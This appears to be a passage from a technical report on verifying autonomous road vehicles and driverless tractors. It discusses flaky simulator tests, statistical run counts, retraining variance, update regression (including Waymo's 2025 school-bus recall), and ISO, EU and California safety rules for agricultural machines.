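Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often a simulated test changes its verdict. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four setups and 100 for a fifth, which was slower, and ran every test ten times. They had already fixed the random seeds and, where the simulator allowed it, the traffic lights and the types of the other vehicles. The last two columns show the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others:

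| Driving system and simulator | Minutes per run | Keeping to the lane | Keeping clear of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's own autopilot | 1.5 | 6% | 7% |
| Pylot, a modular system, in CARLA | 5.6 | 1% | 6% |
| Transfuser, an end-to-end system, in CARLA | 12 | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG's own autopilot | 2 | 67% | 74% |
| BeamNG's autopilot alone on a single-lane road | 1 | 1% | Not tested |

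The three researchers conclude that modular systems give fewer flaky tests than end-to-end ones. They suggest that Pylot's conventional controller smooths out errors that Transfuser's single network passes straight to the steering. The lane-keeping results support this, but the results for other vehicles do not, and the study includes only one system of each type.

Some testers discard flaky tests, which is a mistake because these tests can reveal collisions. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one with a physically impossible event, in which the streets disappeared beneath the car. In nine of the others, the car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in the rest.

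Repeating tests also reveals more failures, but running new tests reveals more for the same computing time. In 1,000 single runs, Pylot came too close to another vehicle in 19 tests. When the researchers ran each test ten times and kept the worst result, the number rose to 66. Running 10,000 different tests would have taken the same computing time and, at the original rate, revealed about 190 failures. Repeats are useful for measuring how often the car fails in one situation that matters.

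An earlier study of CARLA, *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), repeated scenes with cars and pedestrians and found positions up to 59 centimetres from their average, more than the half-metre gap at which Amini and colleagues counted a collision. Variation of that size could turn a pass into a failure. It stayed within acceptable limits only before the first collision and while the computer ran at 75% of its capacity or less.

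Testers can avoid variation between runs by choosing another simulator. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none in MetaDrive. However, MetaDrive's simpler graphics make it less suitable for testing a camera-based detector. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead runs each test in two simulators and treats verdicts as more reliable when both agree. If they disagree about a dangerous scenario, it is worth testing on a track, because the simulator that shows a crash may be right.

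Running one test 300 times in a perfectly repeatable simulator gives the same result 300 times, so the repeats add no evidence. To learn how often a real car would fail, testers have to vary what varies in reality, such as the moment a pedestrian steps out or the noise in the camera image. A repeatable simulator at least lets them choose that variation themselves.

### How many clean runs are enough

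Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian in 20 runs out of 20. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The car could therefore still fail in 14% of such encounters. To find how many clean runs would rule out a given failure rate, testers solve the same equation for the number of runs:

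n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This is the mileage calculation with runs in place of miles. The times below apply the running times that Amini and colleagues report to a single computer:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 5.6 minutes a run | Time at 12 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 20 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 28 hours | 2.5 days |
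| 0.1% | 2,995 | 12 days | 25 days |

These figures are for one situation. Fifty situations at the 1% level would take 14,950 runs, or about 58 days at 5.6 minutes each. CARLA often runs slower than real time, and the scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes on average. Testers can split simulated runs among many computers, but each run on a test track needs a car and a crew.

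A single failure raises the number of runs needed at the 1% level from 299 to 473. This gives teams a reason to blame the simulator, make a small change and start counting again, which makes a faulty car more likely to pass. A car that fails once in 20 encounters has a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, but a 74% chance of at least one clean series if the team allows itself three attempts. Testers should set the number of runs in advance and count every one.

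### Two trainings, two networks

The training program sets a network's initial weights at random and shuffles the images, so developers who train the same design twice on the same data with different random seeds get two different networks.

The average scores of those networks are often close, at least when the training data are plentiful. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four object detectors three times each on a large public image collection, and each detector's scores had a standard deviation between 0.06 and 0.15 points out of 100. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) trained a street-scene detector five times, and its scores varied more, with an average of 51.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Three trainings of the planner in *CLOVER* (2026) gave scores within 0.02 points of each other on NAVSIM, which always gives a fixed planner the same score.

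The spread can be much larger when data are scarce. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a detector to eight small tasks with very few examples each. The standard deviation across three seeds averaged 28% of the score, and on one task the three scores were 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2. A tractor maker with few images of people among crops may see a spread closer to this than to that found on the large public collections, so it should train several times before concluding that a change has helped.

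Small improvements can be due to chance, even with more data. In *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026), adding synthetic images changed one pedestrian detector's score by no more than changing the random seed might. In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an end-to-end planner with three seeds. It scored 96.52 on average in Bench2Drive, with a spread of 0.65. Their new method beat a comparison version by an average of 0.60 points, within that spread. It scored higher with all three seeds, but a change with no effect would do so one time in eight.

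*torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tried up to 10,000 random seeds for an image classifier. Most results were similar, but it was surprisingly easy to find a network that was much better or worse than average.

A stable average can hide differences that matter more for safety. For example, two versions of a detector could each find 950 of the 1,000 people in a test set, but the new version could miss 50 people whom the old one found. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) calls such changes in individual answers prediction churn and says they may be especially severe for unusual examples. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found churn even among images that a network had classified correctly.

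Averaging the outputs of several networks reduces churn and can improve accuracy. With the street-scene detector, averaging all five networks raised the score from 51.5 to 54.3, but a vehicle that runs five networks needs about five times the computing power. Whichever method developers choose, testers have to test the exact weights that will go into the vehicle, because a good result for one training run is a poor guide to which people the next one will miss.

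### What an update does to earlier evidence

Engineers do not have to repeat every test after an update, but they need a reason for each one they skip:

| Change | Evidence that usually still counts | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Brakes, steering and camera hardware | Detector tests in every situation, monitor thresholds, closed-loop drives |
| New planning rules | Offline results for the detector | Closed-loop drives, and the pass marks derived from the old planner |
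| New computer or number format | Records of the training data | Timing, and a comparison of old and new outputs on the same images |
| Retrained end-to-end network | Brakes, steering and path following | Everything that depends on the planned path |
| Tighter limits on where or when the machine works | Results for the conditions that remain | Recognition of the new limits |

The last row shows why restricting a machine is a useful first response to a fault. In 2026, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed down and then drove into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, while it was still developing a permanent remedy. Most earlier evidence about dry roads still applies after a change like that.

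When the driving software itself changes, testers run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare them one by one. Suppose the old version fails 200 of 10,000 simulated drives and the new one fails 180:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 9,760 | 40 |
| **Old version fails** | 60 | 140 |

After the update, 60 drives that had failed passed, and 40 that had passed failed. If the update had no real effect, each of these 100 drives would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. This is moderate evidence of an overall improvement. The 40 new failures matter more than the net gain of 20, because if 30 of them involve school buses, the developer should not release the update.

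Flaky tests complicate this comparison because some of the 100 changes may come from the simulator. Testers should therefore repeat each changed drive with both versions, enough times to distinguish a real difference from chance. If the old version fails 2 runs in 20 and the new one 5 in 20, chance alone would produce an increase at least that large about one time in five.

### Trying the new version in shadow mode

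Developers can also run the new version in shadow mode while the old version drives the vehicle. Herd and colleagues call the new version's recorded outputs "safe probes" because engineers can count successes and failures without putting anyone at risk.

Shadow mode is good at revealing disagreements between the old and new versions on real roads, including when lenses are dirty. If the old version waits behind a bus and the new one would move, engineers can review the recording and decide which was right. Engineers need another way to find cases where both versions make the same mistake, because these produce no disagreement.

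Like other offline tests, shadow mode cannot show how the drive would have continued with the new version in control. For example, the new version might have corrected its error by braking a second later, and engineers have to find that out in simulation or on a track.

Shadow mode also needs as much exposure to rare events as ordinary driving does. A month-long shadow-mode test in July would include few school buses because most schools are closed.

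### A recall caused by an update

The school-bus recall of December 2025 shows how an update can make an old feature dangerous. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, covers 3,067 vehicles. Their software had for some time included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did not cause the problem behind the recall until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

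Nobody had changed the feature that made the car move, so testing only the changed parts would have left it out. Testing the predictor alone might also have missed the fault, because the danger came from how the other feature used the predictor's output. A closed-loop test with a stopped school bus could have revealed the fault.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known incident, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. NHTSA opened its own investigation that month and noted that Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. The fault first appeared with the August release, so those 100 million miles could not have revealed it.

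The company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles over those seven weeks, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. By the mileage calculation, less than two weeks without a citation would show that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of that level would take about 36 million miles without a citation, or 18 weeks of school term.

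Waymo said that the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents, and The Robot Report writes that five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

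At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may be true, but passing the bus was still hazardous.

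A test that checked only the repaired cause would have passed in January. After a fix, engineers should test for the hazard itself, in this case a car passing a stopped school bus for any reason, and they should include the remote staff in the test.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had been adequate in 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had occurred after the update (Reuters, in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police do not issue a citation for every violation. Three weeks later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two other faults, entering closed motorway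 lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

### Does variation rule out certification?

The usual reply to some critics' claim that nobody can certify a machine whose behaviour may differ between runs is that safety claims about failure rates have always been statistical. Two brakes from the same factory differ slightly, and nobody expects a certificate to promise that neither will ever fail.

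The reply is right about hardware but doesn't account for software. For software, both aviation guidance and ISO 26262 prescribe a rigorous process instead of a permitted failure rate, so accepting a measured failure rate for a neural network is a real change. Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a rigorous process and a numerical target for the learned component.

A fixed network on suitable hardware can be as repeatable as any other program, which also weakens the critics' argument. Its behaviour on new images is hard to predict because specifications are missing and testing is incomplete, and this would be true even if every run were identical. Sampling planners and small timing differences make runs vary, but testers can still make a statistical claim as long as the test runs vary in the same way as the machine does in use.

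The number of test runs required is a more serious obstacle. BMW's example allowed one failure to react in 2 million encounters. Showing this directly at 95% confidence would take about 6 million runs without a failure. A thousand computers could finish these in 23 days at 5.6 minutes per run, but the result would be only as good as the simulator. It would also apply only to the version tested. A developer that releases new software every few weeks has to gather this evidence again for each release or justify why the old evidence still applies after each change.

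## Assuring agricultural machines

Waymo's cars drive more than three million miles a week, so a new software version soon builds up a record. A maker of driverless tractors may have a few hundred machines, which work only in season and rarely meet anyone. Much of the road-vehicle method still applies. Engineers can list the hazards, write contracts, test the detector offline and stage encounters with dummies. Other parts of the method work less well in a field:

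| Step | Road vehicle | Driverless tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the operating conditions | Hard, because city traffic keeps changing | Easier, because a field has a fixed boundary, but the crop grows |
| Fall back to a safe state | Stopping can cause a crash | Stopping is usually safe |
| Compare with human drivers | Police and insurance records give a rate | Accident records rarely identify driverless tractors |
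| Measure the accident rate in use | Hundreds of millions of miles | Perhaps a few hundred thousand hours a year |
| Follow a standard on insufficiencies | ISO 21448 | No direct counterpart |

### People, crops and implements

A pedestrian on a city street is usually in full view for at least a moment, but in a field of maize the camera may capture only a person's hat or arm. Workers also kneel to clear a blocked planter or lie down in the shade at lunchtime. On family farms, children may play where the tractor works, and many crops grow taller than a child.

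Part 2 of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), the standard known as ISO 18497, lists 18 typical reasons why a machine detects a person late or not at all. Most are insufficiencies rather than faults:

- Crops, dust, fog or rain hide the person, or dust on the sensor narrows its view.
- Low sun, reflections or darkness make the results unreliable.
- The person's clothes match the background, or a thermal camera finds no difference in temperature between the person and the surroundings.
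- Uneven ground tilts the sensor, so a laser beam hits the soil or points at the sky.
- A tool or cover on the machine blocks the view.

The tilting matters even at short range. Suppose a laser scans a horizontal plane 1 metre above the ground. If the tractor's nose rises by 5 degrees, the beam is almost 1.9 metres high 10 metres ahead and passes over most people's heads.

ISO states that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions and suggests combining complementary technologies, although a dust cloud can affect them all. The simple backup that works on roads only detects whether something occupies the space ahead. It works less well in a field, because that space is often full of plants that the tractor is meant to drive through. The standard lists mistaking passable grass or crops for an obstacle as a typical error. The backup therefore has to tell a person from a plant, which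 is the task that made a learned component necessary.

An attached implement widens the danger area. A planter 12 metres wide extends 4.5 metres beyond each side of a tractor 3 metres wide, so a person well clear of the tractor may still be in the planter's path. If the tractor turns at the end of a row with a radius of 8 metres, the outer end of a rigidly mounted planter follows a radius of 14 metres and moves 1.75 times as fast as the tractor, or 17.5 kilometres per hour when the tractor is travelling at 10. Engineers have to repeat detection tests for each implement, because a raised implement may block a camera's view.

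A driverless tractor has nobody in the cab to notice what the sensors miss, and a remote supervisor can't replace the driver in an emergency. If the supervisor needs 5 seconds to notice a person on a screen and press stop, a tractor moving at 10 kilometres per hour covers 14 metres before the command is sent. Supervisors are more useful for slow decisions, such as whether a stopped machine may restart, provided that their cameras cover the area around the implement. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports a related worry among labour groups, that a tractor might lose its connection and crush a worker. Engineers can test for this conventionally by requiring the tractor to stop by itself when the link fails, then cutting the link and timing the stop.

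Detection rates from road images are a poor guide to how well a detector will find people in fields. Herd and colleagues' detector found 65% of the people in a collection of road scenes, but that figure does not show how well it would detect someone crouching in maize. A tractor maker needs its own measurements, broken down by posture, crop height, dust and light. The most useful measurement is the distance at which the system confirms each person, because engineers can compare it directly with the stopping distance.

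### How far ahead the tractor must detect a person

The stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a tractor stops in 3.3 metres from 10 kilometres per hour and in 10.5 metres from 20. Doubling the speed more than triples the distance.

On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels almost half of the deceleration and leaves about 1.02 metres per second squared. This lengthens the stopping distances further, to 5.2 and 17.9 metres, even if the tyres grip as well as they do on level ground.

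The tractor also keeps moving while the system makes up its mind about what is ahead. Suppose the detector processes 10 frames a second, and the system confirms a person after three detections. Suppose also that the detector finds a person in full view in 95% of frames and a half-hidden person in 50%. If the frames were independent, the system would need 6 frames to confirm the person in full view with a probability of at least 99.99%. For the half-hidden person it would need 22 frames, or 2.2 seconds. Adding the distance covered in that time and a clearance of 1 metre gives the distance at which the person must become detectable:

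| | 10 km/h | 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance, level ground | 3.3 m | 10.5 m |
| Detectable from, person in full view | 6.0 m | 14.8 m |
| Detectable from, half-hidden person | 10.4 m | 23.7 m |

These figures are for a person who stays still. If a tractor is travelling at 10 kilometres per hour, a half-hidden child running towards it at 3 metres per second would cover 12 metres before the tractor stopped, which raises the required distance to about 23 metres.

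Engineers can also reverse the calculation to find a safe speed. If the crop hides a kneeling worker until the tractor is 5 metres away, the same assumptions allow a speed of no more than 4.8 kilometres per hour. At 3 metres, the limit is 2.5 kilometres per hour. A tractor that works at 10 kilometres per hour on bare soil in April may therefore have to drive much more slowly through the same field in July, or stay out of it while anyone might be there.

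Assuming independence between frames is again too optimistic, because the same leaves cover the same arm in one frame after another. Engineers can use the table to set a first requirement, but they have to check it in test runs that cover the machine's whole approach to a dummy in a real crop.

### Too few hours

Suppose a maker has 500 machines and each works 400 hours a year. The fleet then runs for 200,000 hours. If no dangerous event happens in that time, the 3/n bound gives, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than

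3 / 200,000 = 0.000015

or 1.5 in 100,000 per hour. To show a rate below 1 in a million, the fleet needs 3 million hours without an event, which takes 15 years. A single event extends this to almost 24 years. By comparison, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to between 11 and 18 million hours if its cars average 15 to 25 miles per hour.

The machines will change within 15 years. Michael Miiller of the California Association of Winegrape Growers says in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* that makers update their systems every few years. With a new version every three years, each version would collect at most 600,000 hours, enough to show a rate below 5 in a million per hour if they passed without an event. The hours also cover very different situations. If dusty work at dusk makes up 5% of them, a year without an event shows only that the rate in those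 conditions is below 3 in 10,000 per hour.

Staged encounters can fill much of this gap. Suppose a person is in the tractor's path once every 100 hours, and engineers count every failure to stop as a dangerous event. A target of one dangerous event per million hours then allows one failure in 10,000 encounters. The fleet would have only 2,000 real encounters a year, but testers can stage more with dummies. To show that the tractors meet the target, they would need about 30,000 staged encounters without a failure. If each encounter takes three minutes, ten tractors could complete them in about four working weeks.

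That is a realistic amount of work for a large manufacturer, but less so for a start-up. The tests' value depends on whether the dummies' postures, clothes and hiding places match those of real people. Tests in a standing crop take longer, because each run flattens the rows and the next one needs fresh plants. Fleet hours are still useful for showing how often people enter the tractor's path and what they are doing there, which testers need to know to choose the right encounters.

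The lack of recorded injuries involving autonomous tractors is weak evidence that they are safe. Agri-Pulse reports that a committee advising California's workplace regulator found almost no hard data on such injuries, in the state or abroad, largely because reporting systems do not separate autonomous tractors from conventional machines.

Even with good records, total deaths could be a misleading measure of safety. Tractors have killed drivers by rolling over, and removing the driver removes that risk. A driverless fleet could therefore cause fewer deaths in total while hitting more people on foot. An assessor should count the two kinds of harm separately, because drivers benefit from the change while field workers bear the new risk.

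### ISO 25119 and the four parts of ISO 18497

ISO 25119 covers the control systems of tractors, roughly as ISO 26262 covers those of cars. Its four parts address general principles, the concept phase, hardware and software development, and production and operation. As in ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on severity, exposure and avoidability. These ratings determine the required agricultural performance level, from a to e. Higher levels require more reliable hardware and more rigorous software development.

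The method suits a stop button or a steering valve, but like ISO 26262 it does not limit how many people a learned detector may miss. The rating also changes when the tractor has no driver, because avoiding harm then depends on the person in its path. That person may be a child or have their back turned, so engineers should not assume they will step aside.

The 2024 edition of ISO 18497, the standard for autonomous farm machines, split a single document from 2018 into four parts:

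| Part | Subject | What it leaves open for a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine design and vocabulary | How to specify behaviour that comes from training |
| 2 | Obstacle protection | How to choose and check training data |
| 3 | Operating zones | How to keep people out of the zone |
| 4 | Verification and validation | How many trials to run and how many misses to accept |

In the final draft of Part 1, ISO (2024) defines "automatic" as a process in which machine functions "follow defined rules", and adds in a note that these functions can include artificial intelligence. The definition suits a geofence, but a neural network follows defined rules only in the trivial sense that the computer running it follows the rules of arithmetic.

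The same draft defines two zones around the machine. In the hazard zone, the machine could injure a person. The larger warning zone surrounds it, and someone there may end up in the hazard zone unless the machine acts. Based on the stopping calculation, the warning zone for the tractor moving at 10 kilometres per hour would have to reach at least 10.4 metres ahead to protect a half-hidden person who stays still.

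Part 2 requires designers to prevent missed, late, wrongly classified and wrongly located detections. Taken literally, no detector can meet this requirement, and Part 2 itself states that every sensor has limits. Its list of causes mentions training only as a possible reason for an inadequate model. The advice on detection performance is in an informative annex, which manufacturers do not have to follow.

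ISO limits Part 3 to systems that stop a machine from leaving its operating zone by mistake, and excludes the zone itself. An earlier draft, ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2022), explains that this exclusion can cover the zone's location, its physical or virtual boundaries and the risks of its design. A virtual boundary that keeps a tractor in the field doesn't keep a child out, so someone, usually the farmer, has to do that with fences, signs or a check before work starts.

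Part 4 lists five ways of verifying a design: inspection, measurement, testing, simulation and analysis. The final draft (ISO, 2024) requires both tests and simulation for obstacle detection. Validators then judge whether the tests were appropriate, whether they reduced the risk as intended, and whether the control system reaches its performance level under ISO 25119 or ISO 13849, a general machinery standard. The draft's binding text sets no minimum number of trials or maximum miss rate. The published edition includes test objects and 25 pages of example procedures in informative annexes.

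The omissions are partly deliberate. ISO describes the four parts as general principles and expects later standards for particular machines to supply the details, because a vineyard robot and a combine harvester have too little in common to share them. Until such a standard exists for a given machine, its maker has to set and justify the numbers. The maker could use ISO/PAS 8800 as a model for the data and the tests, although ISO wrote it for road vehicles. None of the four parts applies on public roads, so a tractor that drives itself from one field to the next needs a separate safety argument for the trip.

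In Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture*, John Shutske, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, recommends ISO 18497 as a good starting point. He warns that small and medium-sized manufacturers need help with such standards because they lack the specialist teams of larger firms.

### European machinery law

ISO standards are voluntary, but a machine sold in the European Union must comply with the law. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The regulation sets essential health and safety requirements and leaves most technical detail to standards.

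The Regulation has specific requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without constant operator control. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or other protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. An open field with a virtual boundary is hard to describe as enclosed, so most driverless field machines will depend on detection. Where the risk assessment requires remote supervision, the supervisor must receive warnings of dangerous situations and be able to stop the machine, and the machine must not run while the supervisory function is inactive.

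Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess any safety component, or safety system built into a machine, that uses machine learning and has fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* treats this category as central to much of the regime.

It is debatable whether the category includes a person detector whose weights stay fixed after sale. It does if evolving during training is enough, but not if the behaviour must keep evolving after the machine leaves the factory. The narrower reading has some logic, because a component that keeps learning can drift from the version the assessor approved. But a fixed network also lacks a complete specification and can miss a crouching worker just as easily. The safety reasons for an outside assessment therefore apply to both, and a cautious manufacturer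 would seek one in either case.

Many tractors fall under Regulation 167/2013 instead of the Machinery Regulation. It covers the type-approval of agricultural and forestry vehicles, in which a national authority approves a model before sale. It defines a tractor by its pulling power and a design speed of at least 6 kilometres per hour. A weeding robot designed to travel more slowly than that is therefore machinery, while a conventional tractor needs type-approval and only the machinery mounted on it comes under the Machinery Regulation. It is less clear which law applies to a driverless kit for an approved tractor, because the type-approval rules were written for vehicles with drivers. The kit's maker should settle this with the authorities before designing the tests.

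The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including AI that performs a safety function in certain products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a list of products to which these requirements do not apply directly. According to the law's recitals, the aim is to avoid overlaps while keeping a consistent level of protection (Council of the EU, 2026). The European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

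Those requirements will cover much of what ISO 18497 leaves open. In them, the Commission has to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The reporting could eventually produce the accident data that assessors now lack. EUROGIP notes that until the new requirements are in place, the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full and manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act.

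Two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) that voluntary standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. They give the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why.

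The second point is important for tractors, because a detector that falls outside the definition is not subject to the tests. The unions' case is weaker on timing, because the same Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for AI in all regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery has the same date as products that stayed under the Act. The main risk is that the Commission finishes late or writes weaker rules.

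Type-approved tractors have no such deadline. The law that covers them, Regulation 167/2013, was already on the list to which machinery has now moved, and the Commission only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it next writes technical rules under that law. The text adopted by the European Parliament (2026) amends three other regulations but not 167/2013. A field robot may therefore face detailed rules on training data in 2028 while a much heavier driverless tractor does not.

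### California's driver rule

California regulates the operator rather than the detector. Since the 1970s, its workplace safety code has required an operator at the controls of self-propelled farm equipment, to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving machines. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes a narrow exception that lets the operator be elsewhere on the vehicle, within 10 feet of the controls, if the machine moves at no more than 2 miles per hour. At that speed, the tractor in the stopping calculation would halt in about 65 centimetres.

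The rule comes from a workplace regulator because no other agency covers the subject. Reviewing a petition from the manufacturer Monarch Tractor, the Cal/OSHA Standards Board noted that federal rules do not specifically address driverless farm equipment and that California's rules for autonomous vehicles do not apply to farm equipment on private land. The board rejected the petition in 2022. It had rejected an earlier one from equipment manufacturers in 2019, when its *Proposed Petition Decision* found very little data on which to base a safety record.

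In 2024 California's workplace safety division, Cal/OSHA, clarified that driverless tractors may operate if no workers are in the danger zone. At Hopland in Mendocino County, six robots weighing about 900 pounds each treat vines with ultraviolet light at night, though a person in the field still controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner considers this work consistent with the clarification, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed that. The rule protects employees, so it could still allow a driverless tractor to operate with a farmer's child or a walker in the field.

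Manufacturers and farm groups argue that the rule keeps people in danger, because a driverless tractor has no one aboard to be hurt by a rollover or pesticide spray. A farm lobbyist quoted in Agri-Pulse points out that similar machines already run without a rider in California's parks and along its roadsides. Start-ups say they would run out of money if each model had to wait a year or more for a permit.

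Worker representatives want evidence from real farms first, including near misses, and a say in how companies collect it. They can reasonably complain about Monarch's trial, which several Cal/OSHA board members criticised for leaving out farmworker unions and labour groups, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board records that the trial ran under a temporary exemption, which Cal/OSHA granted to two employers in August 2021 for up to five years. Monarch began laying off 97 workers in November 2025, and the exemption was due to expire in August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

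Staff have since drafted four options:

1. Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people.
2. Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing.
3. Require approval for each machine before sale, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses.
4. Make no new rules for now.

The first option makes physical sense because a light machine at walking pace does less damage and stops sooner, but it excludes the tractors that do most of the heavy work. The third option would produce the best data, though farm groups doubt that the agency could handle hundreds of applications. By the end of August 2026, The Mendocino Voice had found no formal notice of a new rule.

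California's law still allows companies to collect some of the farm data that the unions want, although Miiller calls the situation an impasse because the law forbids the work that would produce the data. The rule requires an operator at the controls but does not require that person to steer. A company can let the tractor drive itself with someone on board, record every person it meets and count how often the operator had to step in. It can also stage encounters with dummies in an otherwise empty field. The rule does prevent companies from recording how workers behave around a tractor with nobody in it, for example whether they come to trust it and walk closer. The second option, with an observer standing nearby who can stop the machine, would help to answer that.

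## Writing and judging the safety case

By the time a driverless car is ready for approval, its developer has detector scores for each situation, brake measurements, simulator logs and road-test records. The safety case combines these results into one argument that the car is safe, because none of them can show this alone. The argument lets an outsider trace each conclusion to the results behind it and look for gaps.

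### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops within 32 metres from 50 kilometres per hour on a wet road". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a track-test report. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing a safety case. Engineers put the main claim at the top and split it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. They attach assumptions to the claims that need them, because the argument holds only where the assumptions do. They can also reuse an earlier argument as a pattern with blanks to fill in, which saves work but is dangerous if the pattern does not fit the new machine.

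A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim even though the evidence for it is genuine. For example, a braking test may be accurate, but if the test car had new tyres, worn tyres are a defeater.

### A fragment: striking a pedestrian at night

Suppose a driverless car drives on lit city streets at up to 50 kilometres per hour. Its developer claims that at night the car hits a pedestrian in its path in no more than 20 of every million encounters. The developer allots 14 of those failures to detection, 3 to planning, 1 to the brakes and 2 to driving outside the intended conditions. These numbers are illustrative.

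With a delay of 0.5 seconds and a wet-road deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 31 metres to stop. The developer therefore requires the car to confirm each pedestrian from at least 35 metres away.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits at most 20 pedestrians in a million encounters | The four claims below | The hazard analysis found every way to hit somebody at night | A pedestrian lies under the car when it moves off |
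| Camera and lidar both fail to confirm a pedestrian by 35 m at most 14 times in a million | Recorded approaches: the camera misses at most 5 in 1,000, the lidar at most 2 in 1,000 | The two miss people independently | Both miss people in dark, wet clothes |
| The car fails to brake for a confirmed pedestrian at most 3 times in a million | A million simulated encounters without a failure | The tracker keeps every confirmed pedestrian on its list | The list fills up at a crowded crossing |
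| The brakes fail to stop the car within 31 m at most once in a million | Failure rates of the parts, and track tests on wet asphalt | The road allows 4 m/s² | Ice |
| Driving outside the intended conditions causes at most 2 collisions in a million encounters | Logs from the edges of the domain | The car recognises unlit streets and heavy rain | One row of street lamps fails |

The full list at the crossing is a realistic defeater. Paterson and colleagues note that a car's database of surrounding objects has limited capacity, so the software has to merge or discard some of them. Even a perfect detector would not help a pedestrian if the tracker then dropped them. On ice that limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car would still be travelling at about 18 kilometres per hour when it reached the pedestrian.

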